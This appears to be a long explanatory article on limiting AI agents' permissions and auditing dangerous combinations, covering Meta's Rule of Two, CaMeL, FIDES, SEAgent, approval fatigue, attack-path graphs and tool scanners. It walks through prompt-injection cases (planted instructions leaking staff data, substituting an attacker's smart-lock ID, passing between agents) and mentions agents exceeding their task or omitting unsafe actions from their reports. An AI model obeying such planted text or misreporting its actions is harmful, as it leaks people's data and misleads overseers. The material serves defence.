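| Arguments | Any employee and any manager | Sarah's number and Marcus's number |
| Data returned | The full employee record | Confirmation of the change |
| Delegation | Any sub-agent | None |

The agent has its own identity, and the HR system checks that both the agent and the user may change Sarah's manager. The token identifies them both and expires after ten minutes. A broker holds the password for the HR system. If the tool returns an error, the software behind it tries again, and if the service stays down, the agent tells the user. Under this narrow grant, the change may have to wait when an agent with the master credentials could have finished it.

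The employee numbers make this task unusually easy. If the user had given only names, the agent would also need to search the staff directory before anyone could fill in the arguments. A system like Progent could first allow only the search, then ask the user to approve the change for the Sarah Jenkins the agent found. If the company employs two people with that name, the user would have to choose between them.

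### When the minimum is itself unsafe

Suppose the company now wants the agent to handle such requests unaided. The agent must read the HR inbox, look people up in the staff records and reply to the sender. Contractors with outside email addresses also use the inbox, so it accepts email from anyone, and the agent must be able to reply to anyone.

The support agent needs all three permissions for its task, and together they match the disclosure rule. A message could contain instructions to look up an employee's home address and include it in the reply. The company can limit what an attacker could obtain by narrowing each permission, for example by hiding salaries and allowing only one reply per message. But if the agent needs home addresses to tell employees apart, least privilege still lets it read them.

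Risk-aware gating would not detect the problem either. Iyer and Babu's risk labels rate each tool separately, and they acknowledge that the labels do not capture tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Noyan proposes banning certain combinations outright, and *AgentCap* (2026) has rules that stop an agent from holding hazardous pairs of permissions at the same time. Here, banning the full combination would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from doing the work. If the company wants one agent to do the work, it has to keep all three permissions and control how the agent uses them together, for instance by tracking where data from the staff records may go.

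## How can dangerous combinations be blocked when each permission is needed?

To answer outsiders' email, the HR agent must be able to read the inbox, search the staff records and send replies, so limiting it to the permissions it needs cannot rule out a leak. The company can still restrict how the agent uses these permissions together, for example by limiting what it may do after reading a stranger's message or which data it may put in a reply. Companies had rules of this kind for employees long before AI agents existed.

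### Separation of duty and the Brewer-Nash rule

*Static* separation of duty prevents anyone from holding two conflicting permissions. If nobody who can add a supplier may also approve payments, an employee who wants to pay an invented supplier needs an accomplice. *Dynamic* separation of duty lets one person hold both permissions but not use them in the same session or on the same transaction. An accountant in a small firm could add suppliers and approve payments, but not approve a payment to a supplier she had added. The firm needs fewer staff than under static separation, but its software has to record who did what.

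Both forms rely on a second person who might refuse to take part. A second agent is a weaker safeguard because two agents that run on the same model may both follow the same planted instruction, and one may forward it to the other.

David Brewer and Michael Nash's 1989 paper, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, describes a rule for consultancies in which past access limits future access. The rule groups files by client and groups competing clients together. A consultant may start with any client, but once she has read one bank's files, she cannot read a competing bank's. She can still read an oil company's.

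The rule also restricts writing. Suppose one consultant advises Bank A and an oil company, while another advises Bank B and the same oil company. Neither has read the files of two competitors, but the first could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, where the second could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a consultant write to a client's file only if she cannot read any other client's confidential data.

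A similar rule would suit an agent that needs different permissions for different tasks. Once the agent had either answered an outsider or read staff records, the company could withdraw the other permission for the rest of the session. But the HR agent has to do both to handle a single message, so this rule would stop it halfway through.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a limit on each session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties at once:

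- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes any change, so the rule also covers a planted instruction to delete a file.

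Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with a planted instruction to forward the user's private mail. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The HR agent needs outsiders' mail and real staff records, so its developer would have to restrict or check the replies.

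An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate externally. But the web text stays in its context, so a planted instruction could still cause the agent to damage those systems unless it also loses the ability to change them.

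Meta published no evaluation of the rule. The rule works only if someone correctly identifies which properties each tool gives an agent, and if no untrusted text carries over into a new session. An agent that rereads its saved notes could bring a planted instruction into a later session. The rule also allows an agent that reads only trusted text to change production systems, so it would not necessarily have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

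### CaMeL and fixed plans

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but prevents untrusted text from controlling its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one language model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. That model writes a short program that determines which tools the agent can call and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each tool call.

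For the HR agent, the program might take the newest message, have the second model extract an employee's name from it, look up that person's office phone number and send the number to whoever asked. Someone who sent a message demanding everyone's home address could not add a step to this program.

The message could still change the data that passes through the steps. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart-home agent. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. A planted instruction in the message substituted the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. A rule against using IDs from untrusted messages would have prevented this but also blocked the owner's request.

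Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while maintaining "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger reduction when they tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output.

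Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1, where the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but they caution that it may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to overcome its defences. They tested CaMeL without its optional rules about data, so these results show only how well it protects the plan.

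### FIDES and labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a staff record, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

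FIDES uses the labels to check tool calls against two basic rules. One allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The first rule would block every reply the HR agent sends, because a stranger's email influences each one, so the company would have to apply only the second rule to replies. The agent could send an office phone number that anyone is allowed to read, but not a home address from the same record. A planted instruction could still affect what the reply said, but could not make it disclose data that the recipient isn't allowed to read.

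FIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder so that the text can't influence the planning model. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing the text. If the model opens the text, FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. The planning model can instead have a separate model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on it.

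The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because its planning model could open the hidden text and carry on. A simpler agent that could not open hidden text resisted every attack even without the rules, but it completed fewer tasks on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

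| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent without rules completed an average of 84.3% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 50.0% for FIDES. Some of this loss is deliberate. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused placeholders or opened text unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it acts, used FIDES better.

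The perfect security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data that at least one AgentDojo attack used. A company has no list of future attacks to work from, and if it wrongly labels outsiders' text as trusted, a planted instruction can get past FIDES. FIDES also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, and it does not hide which tools the agent uses. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a staff record mentions an illness, anyone who sees the booking can infer the illness.

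### SEAgent and forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent uses *mandatory access control*, meaning system-wide rules that apply regardless of what an individual agent decides. It keeps a graph of the current task, with an arrow for each transfer of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has fixed labels, such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy or private. The rules forbid certain paths through the graph. For example, one rule blocks sensitive changes that follow from unfiltered outside text, and another blocks emails that follow from reading highly sensitive personal data.

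On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent raised false alarms on none of the tasks that used one or two tools and on 5.13% of those that used three or more. In both false alarms, the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

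These results do not show how often SEAgent would block useful work in AgentDojo, where agents often have to act on other people's messages. SEAgent's standard rules would probably stop the HR agent, because it has to send email after reading staff records, which contain personal data. The company could write a more precise rule that also checks the recipient's address.

SEAgent assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile text prompts them to, but in the experiments on excess privilege, agents often chose more powerful tools after ordinary errors. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, so it will miss a dangerous path that nobody thought to forbid. When a rule requires the user to decide, one option is to allow the path permanently, so a careless choice would leave it open.

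### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks an agent's whole set of tools before a session starts. Each tool has a policy that gives the highest classification of data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside the company, and which networks it may run on. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor combines these policies by taking the strictest value for each item, so adding a tool can make the combined policy stricter but never looser.

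In the system's strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool handles. The looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps internal, confidential and restricted data away from tools that send data outside. In both modes, the system also tracks which data the agent actually reads. If the agent reads something that must not leave the company and then calls an outbound tool, the system ends the session.

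Schneider and colleagues created a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, then checked every possible pair and group of three.

| Combination | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies (120) | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Groups of three policies (560) | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These percentages do not measure how many attacks the system stops, because the researchers did not run any. They used only three examples to demonstrate tracking data during a session. The percentages also do not show what share of real tasks would fail, because every combination counts equally, whether agents need it every day or nobody would use it.

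The catalogue gives a better idea of how much usefulness is lost. In strict mode, an agent cannot both read files and keep a to-do list, because the file reader is classified as confidential and the planning tool only as internal. Such mismatches account for 91 of the 95 blocked pairs. The looser mode allows that pair, but an agent that can read files still cannot search the web. In both modes, the email policy conflicts with every other policy, so the HR agent could not run. Under the published rules, even a session with only the email tool seems to fail, because the catalogue classifies the tool as both internal and outbound.

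The system blocks a higher share of groups of three than of pairs, but every blocked group of three in this catalogue contains at least one blocked pair, so a check of pairs would have caught them all. The system could catch a conflict that appears only among three tools if, for example, one tool could run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Each pair would share a network, but no single network would be common to all three.

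Schneider and colleagues argue that the strictness is justified because a company can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but cannot undo a leak. This is reasonable, but correcting a blocked task usually means relaxing a policy, and they acknowledge that developers tend to prefer permissive policies for their own tools. They therefore recommend that a central security team set minimum classifications.

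### Splitting permissions between agents

A company could let one agent read the inbox, another read the staff records and a third send replies, so that no agent has all three permissions. But the agents have to exchange information to do the job, and a planted instruction can be passed along with it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieved the applicants' details, along with a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. Neither agent followed the instruction, because CaMeL treated the database contents as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put its summary into a request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the Slack message and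 also emailed the details to the outside address. In the larger test on AgentDojo, every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL crossed between agents in this way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem can arise in any hierarchy of two or more agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data. They assume only that a user can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent.

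Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software stops agents from putting anything derived from a tool's output into an instruction. No attack succeeded in their tests, and the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed was 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

Separate channels prevent an agent from treating another agent's data as instructions, but the agent still receives the data. If the user's own request involves emailing an outsider, the agent may include private details from that data. Preventing this requires labels that stay attached to data when agents exchange it, and rules about who may receive it. Brewer and Nash's restriction on writing addressed the same problem. Multi-CaMeL can carry such labels, but the tests included no rules that used them.

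SEAgent also follows information from one agent to another. In Ji and colleagues' example, a search agent from an untrusted supplier asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocks the action because the graph shows a path from the search agent to the lock, which the search agent has no permission to use. This was a worked example rather than a large test.

Splitting permissions can still help, particularly if the company limits what the agents can exchange. For example, it could let the inbox agent pass on only an employee number and a request type from a fixed list. An outsider might still get the agent to pass on the wrong number, but could not use it to send the other agents written instructions.

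### Human approval and its limits

Meta's Rule of Two, FIDES and SEAgent can all leave the hardest cases to a person. Human approval is a form of separation of duty in which the agent proposes an action and a person allows it. If the approver is the user who gave the agent its task, approval can stop a planted instruction but not a dishonest user. An employee who asks an agent to pay her expense claim should not also approve the payment.

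An agent that asks before every consequential action can make many requests for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these requests on AgentDojo's tasks in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, using OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, which gives the planning model information about the security rules so that it can avoid breaking them. The table includes only approvals in tasks the agent completed.

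| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when an action breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia needed no approvals on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites. The tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

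Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text once instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten things to do, one approval can replace ten. But the user has to notice any planted instruction in the email. If they miss it, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve legitimate actions and reject harmful ones. But people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them, a problem called confirmation fatigue. They cite earlier research on this problem but did not measure it. Invariant Labs described a similar habit among Claude Desktop users.

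If the HR agent sends 1,000 replies a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews will take more than eight hours. The reviewer will probably be more careful if the company requires approval only for replies that contain private data or go to an unfamiliar address. The approval request should show the full reply, the recipient and the message that prompted the reply. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing the security labels, which an attacker cannot change. The meltdown experiments showed that an agent's summary is less reliable.

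Better labels and rules can reduce the number of approvals needed for security, but they do not catch ordinary mistakes. If the HR agent looks up the wrong John Smith and sends his office phone number, the reply may satisfy every rule.

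## How are combined permission risks audited?

An audit of combined permissions determines what each person, program and AI agent could reach with all its rights combined. While someone approving a request usually looks at one new right, an auditor has to look at every right an account has accumulated, including those from old projects, nested groups and forgotten exceptions.

### The steps of an audit

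An audit has seven steps:

1. List the principals, the tools each agent can call, and the credentials each principal can read.
2. Work out the rights each principal has in effect, after group memberships, wildcards and denials.
3. State the combination rules and the forbidden outcomes.
4. Compute what each principal can reach.
5. Choose which rights to remove.
6. Test that people can still do their work and that the dangerous route no longer works.
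7. Watch how principals use the rights that remain.

An ordinary computer can compute a closure in less than a second, so most of the work is finding out which rights exist. Suppose an auditor looks up a finance analyst and finds two direct grants, to read invoices and to run reports. She also belongs to a group for month-end staff, which belongs to a larger group that can export the customer database. A settings file on her laptop contains a token that lets her start jobs on the company's servers. She can therefore export every customer record and run programs on the servers, although neither right is listed under her name.

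### Conflict rules in accounting systems

An accounting system can have thousands of permissions, so auditors group them into business functions such as "maintain suppliers" and "approve payments". They list the pairs of functions that one person should not have together. A program breaks down each employee's roles into permissions, matches these to functions, and reports anyone who has both functions in a forbidden pair. With 100 functions there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the company has to decide which of them matter.

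This kind of check applies each conflict rule once to the permissions a user has been assigned, and does not follow the further access those permissions make possible. Suppose a clerk can maintain suppliers and reset her colleagues' passwords, including the password of the manager who approves payments. She passes the check because her own roles do not include payment approval, but she can reset the manager's password, sign in as him and approve payments. To catch this, the auditor has to work out which other accounts she can reach and apply the conflict rules to their permissions combined with her own.

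The check can also raise false alarms. If an employee maintains suppliers for a German subsidiary and approves payments only for a French one, a rule that ignores subsidiaries will flag her even though she can't pay a supplier she invented. The number of reported conflicts therefore doesn't show how many could actually be used. To find out, an auditor would have to test a sample of the flagged employees by hand, as well as a sample of the others to learn what the rules miss. One likely gap is a permission to write directly to the supplier table, if nobody has matched it to the "maintain suppliers" function.

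### Attack-path graphs for Windows directories

When someone signs in to a Windows computer, the computer keeps a ticket so that the user doesn't have to enter the password for every service. An intruder who controls the computer can use that ticket. If the ticket's owner administers other computers, the intruder can take over those too, without exploiting a software flaw, and collect the tickets there. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an *identity snowball attack*.

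The Heat-ray system draws a graph of machines, accounts and groups, in which an arrow from one to another means that the first can control the second. A machine has an arrow to every account that signs in there. An account has arrows to its groups and to the machines it administers, and a group has arrows to the machines its members administer. Any path through the graph is a possible attack.

The researchers drew this graph for an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using data from eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 of the machines in use at random and found that an intruder who started at any of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

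The graph leaves out sign-in times, which amounts to assuming that people keep signing in to the same machines. To see how much this mattered, Dunagan and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 machines, assuming instead that every ticket disappears straight after sign-in. From the median machine, an intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day. Both calculations count possible routes. The share of false alarms is unknown because a firewall could block some routes and the researchers tried only some of the techniques, in a controlled environment.

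BloodHound, now a widely used tool for drawing such graphs, covers many more kinds of permission. In February 2026, Chaslin described an extension that adds Windows privileges and logon rights. In his example, the graph shows that one user has both the backup right and the right to sign in remotely on the same two servers. A graph can represent the danger of this pair only if the software adds an arrow when both rights are present. BloodHound already does this for the two directory replication rights.

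The extension can collect its data in two ways. Reading the domain's central policies requires only an ordinary account but misses rights set on individual machines. Querying each machine finds those rights too, but the auditor's account needs administrator rights on every machine, which makes it one of the most dangerous accounts in the organisation. The results also need protection. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data effectively showed how to break into it.

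Some of the data may also be false. In Heat-ray, each machine reported its own list of administrators, which an intruder could have changed. The sign-in records came from the domain controllers, so a compromised machine could not hide who had signed in to it.

### Cloud permissions

Cloud providers let developers grant permissions with *wildcards*, patterns that match many actions. For example, a developer whose program needs to read one file can write a short rule that allows every action on the storage service. This saves time, but it can grant hundreds of permissions.

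*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. The paper's tool, PrivLess, finds each call to a cloud service in an application's source code and looks up the permission it requires. It then compares the required permissions with those in the application's settings. One application had five functions for managing a list of tasks. Each function needed only one permission, but the developers had given all five the same six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

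Across all the applications, developers granted 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess found that the code required 1,896. Wildcards account for nearly all the difference.

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wildcards in their permissions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 529,500 |
| Without | 605 | 14.72 | 8,900 |

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, which reflects ordinary practice better than the totals do.

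These figures could be wrong in either direction. PrivLess misses calls that go through some third-party libraries or directly over the web, so it may count a necessary permission as excess. It can also count an unexplained permission as necessary if the function uses the same service for similar purposes. Yeboah-Duako and Datta did not check a sample of the 789 applications by hand to measure either error. The totals also cover only actions, not the data they apply to, so an application that needs to read one folder but can read every folder in the account would appear to have exactly the right permission.

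PrivLess measures how far an application's permissions exceed what it needs, so it does not report dangerous combinations of needed permissions. The study also looked for permissions that could help an attacker gain more authority, but it classified each one separately, by keyword. It found such permissions in 93 applications, but only 19 applications needed them. The paper reports the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%.

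Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer tools for checking permissions in running systems. Amazon's Zelkova, for example, translates the conditions in a policy into logic and evaluates them with a solver. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that such tools find excess permissions only after someone has granted them, whereas PrivLess can check an application's source code before its developers deploy it. A company could use both, since source code doesn't show what an administrator later changes by hand.

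### Scanners for agent tools

A company that wants to connect an agent to a new MCP server can scan the server first. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner called mcp-sec-audit, which combines static and dynamic checks. The static check searches the source code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. The dynamic check runs the server in an isolated environment, sends it hostile inputs, and records the files it opens, the commands it runs and the network connections it makes.

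Both checks were tested on nine servers that outside developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The static check flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it cannot read JavaScript. The dynamic check flagged all nine. A company that ran only the static check would have received a clean result for seven vulnerable servers, so a scanner should report "not checked" when it cannot read a program.

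The scanner's dynamic result of nine out of nine does not show that it can tell unsafe servers from safe ones, because the test included no safe servers. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored the same. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. This suggests that the scanner was responding to something all five did rather than to their individual flaws.

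Huang and colleagues also ran the scanner on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions. It detected risky abilities in 367 (74.7%). The 100% detection rate they report covers only the samples whose descriptions contained explicit signs of such an ability. The scanner rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk, so a company that looked only at high scores would have missed most of them.

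The evidence on false alarms is better for the scanner SkillScan. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used it to examine 31,132 agent skills and flagged 26.1% of them for at least one weakness. Their broad definition of a weakness includes poor habits, such as not specifying which version of a software package to install. To measure the scanner's accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable ones. SkillScan caught 52 of these. It also flagged 8 of the 137 harmless skills, four of which were legitimate security tools.

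SkillScan's false-alarm rate was 8 in 137, or about 5.8%, but the share of its warnings that are wrong depends on how common vulnerable skills are. In the test, almost a third of the skills were vulnerable, and 13% of its warnings were wrong. If a company scanned 1,000 skills, of which 50 were vulnerable, SkillScan would catch about 41 of them at the same error rates. It would also flag about 55 harmless skills, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

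Neither scanner checks combinations across products. mcp-sec-audit adds up the risks of a single server's abilities, and Liu and colleagues exclude chains of skills from their study. An auditor can still use a scanner to list what each tool can do, then apply the combination rules to everything connected to the same agent.

### Rights spread over several agents

Agents can also affect each other by exchanging messages or sharing files. In July 2026, Parisel proposed a graph of this influence. The graph has an arrow from agent U to agent V only if U can write something that V can read or the two can communicate directly. Their permissions must also be far enough apart in the company's structure.

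Parisel measures the distance between two resources by arranging the company as a tree, with the company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and teams at depth 3. If the smallest unit containing both resources is at depth *D*, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Before that factor, the distance is 1/2 for resources in different divisions, 1/8 for different departments of one division, and 1/32 for different teams in one department. If agents U and V share a file or queue, U's influence on V is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that communicate directly, the calculation uses all their permissions. The graph includes an arrow from U to V if the influence reaches a threshold, θ, that the company chooses.

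The method then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach through the arrows. It reports a problem if those permissions are too far apart, if the company has not approved an arrow, or if the graph contains one of three patterns that Parisel calls collusion. In one pattern, an agent can influence whoever approves its access. In another, an agent that approves access can influence the agent receiving it. The third is a connection between parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

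In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests the release of a document and another decides whether to release it. The requesting agent can write to the queue of evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. The requesting agent can also write a market-risk report in the finance department, and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in engineering. The distance between the report and the policy is 1/8 × 1.75, or 0.21875, which equals the example's threshold, so the graph has an arrow between the agents and the method reports collusion.

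The warning in this case depends on permissions that have little to do with the problem. If the deciding agent could no longer read the deployment policy, the greatest distance would be 1.75/32, or about 0.055. The arrow and the warning would disappear, but the requesting agent could still influence the decision through the queue. A company could avoid this by using a much lower threshold when looking for collusion, but it would get more arrows and probably more false alarms.

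Parisel tested the method only on an invented company with ten agents. He leaves for future work how to set the thresholds and how many of the warnings are correct. He also acknowledges that an arrow between two agents does not prove that data moves between them, and that the distance measure treats reading a resource the same as deleting it. For now, auditors can use the graph to choose which connections to review first. They could also compute a single closure over the combined permissions of all agents that can communicate. This needs no threshold, but it assumes that any of these agents could fully control the others.

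### Choosing what to remove

To make a principal safe, an auditor has to remove at least one permission from every minimal unsafe set. The support agent had two such sets, {b, r} and {t, b, m}. Removing the right to read backups (b) is enough, because b is in both sets. If the company wants to keep b, it has to remove the right to run jobs (r) and also the right to either read outsiders' tickets (t) or post replies (m).

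A longer list of removals can be better than the shortest one. If the agent uses the backups to recover lost attachments every day but hardly ever runs jobs, the company might prefer to remove r and m and have an employee send the replies. The company could also make a combination rule untrue. If engineers take the credentials out of the backed-up files, b no longer leads to c, and {b, r} becomes safe. The company would still have to deal with {t, b, m}, because the agent could disclose other private files.

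In a large organisation, nobody can compare all the possible removals by hand. Heat-ray searches for a *sparse cut*, a small set of arrows whose removal separates many pairs of machines. A cut's score is the total penalty for removing its arrows divided by the number of pairs they separate, and a lower score is better. If every arrow has a penalty of 1, removing five arrows to separate a million pairs (0.000005) is better than removing one to separate a thousand (0.001). Finding the best cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray estimates each arrow's importance from a sample of the shortest paths through the graph, which takes just under a minute.

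The cost of removing an arrow varies because people need some of their rights. In each round, Heat-ray proposes 900 changes, and an administrator approves some and rejects some. Heat-ray uses these answers to learn a formula for this cost, based on 12 simple counts such as how many groups lead to the arrow. When the researchers gave every arrow the same cost, the proposals worked about as well in the first two rounds, but over the next six they left an average of 21.4% more machines from which an intruder could start a large attack.

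Dunagan and colleagues compared ten rounds of Heat-ray with simpler rules. The table shows how many of 1,000 machines would still let an intruder reach more than 1,000 others.

| Changes | Machines |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to one machine each | more than 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 groups | more than 503 |
| Both of these rules | more than 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
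| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The first round needed only 78 changes. Nine removed administrator rights from large groups, and 69 made automated scripts run without exposing a powerful account's ticket. Most later changes limited where powerful accounts could sign in. These accounts kept their permissions but left fewer tickets on machines that an intruder might control. Auditors should therefore consider limiting where credentials are exposed, as well as removing permissions.

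The researchers calculated the reduction from 981 to 41 on the graph and did not test it in the organisation after the changes had been made. They judged which proposals were acceptable using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. Their count of acceptable changes is unclear, since the text gives 1,745 but the breakdown by type adds up to 2,217.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) lists several later methods for choosing which arrows to block. It also considers an attacker who can see the whole graph and choose the best route still open, which is a sensible assumption because an intruder can run a graphing tool too.

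### Testing the change

A test of reduced permissions has to show that necessary work still succeeds and that the system now refuses the removed actions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta did both for PrivLess. They selected five applications and tried to run each with its original and reduced permissions, on real AWS and on an AWS emulator. They also called actions that PrivLess had removed, and the system refused every one.

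One application could not run. In the other four, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same way on an imitation of AWS before and after PrivLess changed their permissions. But six of the 29 failed both times, which is little evidence that they still had the permissions they needed. Of the remaining two functions, one could not run in the test, and the other lost a permission it needed because PrivLess had missed a call in third-party code. On real AWS, 21 of the 31 behaved the same way, and deployment problems prevented nine of the other ten from running.

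Rare tasks are the hardest to test. An auditor might remove every right that nobody has used for 90 days, but this could include the right to restore files after a disaster or close the financial accounts at year-end. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that tools that work out permissions from logs similarly miss any part of a program that nobody has run. The people responsible for a system should therefore list its rare tasks and rehearse them before the rights are permanently removed.

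The auditor also has to recompute the closure, because the support agent can restore b if it can still edit its own permissions. The company has to rotate any credentials the agent copied earlier.

### What logs can miss

Windows' general setting for logging privilege use does not cover the backup and restore rights unless a second setting is also on. Microsoft advises leaving the second setting off because it can create an event for every file. An auditor who sees only that the general setting is on could wrongly conclude that the log would show someone copying the password database with the backup right. Windows can also record one event whenever an account signs in with a sensitive privilege, which produces fewer events. Those events show who could have used the backup right and when, but not which files they read.

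Even a complete log can hide a combination. Suppose an outsider's ticket tricks the support agent into sending private files from a backup. The company's systems might record three events:

| System | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | Support agent opened ticket 4812 | Allowed |
| Backup system | Service account read a network settings file | Allowed |
| Email | Support address replied to ticket 4812 | Allowed |

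An alert for refused requests would not fire, because the systems refused nothing. Each event is also part of the agent's normal work. The three systems use different names for the agent, so an investigator who read all three logs might not realise that the events were related.

The company can show which tool calls belong to the same task by attaching a task identifier to each call. The log should record whose request started the task, which agent made the call, and where the data in the reply came from. The software that runs the tools has to write these entries, because agents often leave unsafe actions out of their own reports. If the log contains private text or credentials, it needs as much protection as the original data.

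A monitoring program can then raise an alert when one task uses all the permissions in an unsafe set. But if the support agent properly uses a backup for 20 tickets a day, the program will raise 20 false alarms a day. It could instead alert only when a reply contains backup data that the recipient has no right to see, but this requires labels on the data as well as a record of the calls. The program would also have to track data across tasks, since an agent could save a file's contents in its notes on Monday and send them to an outsider on Tuesday.
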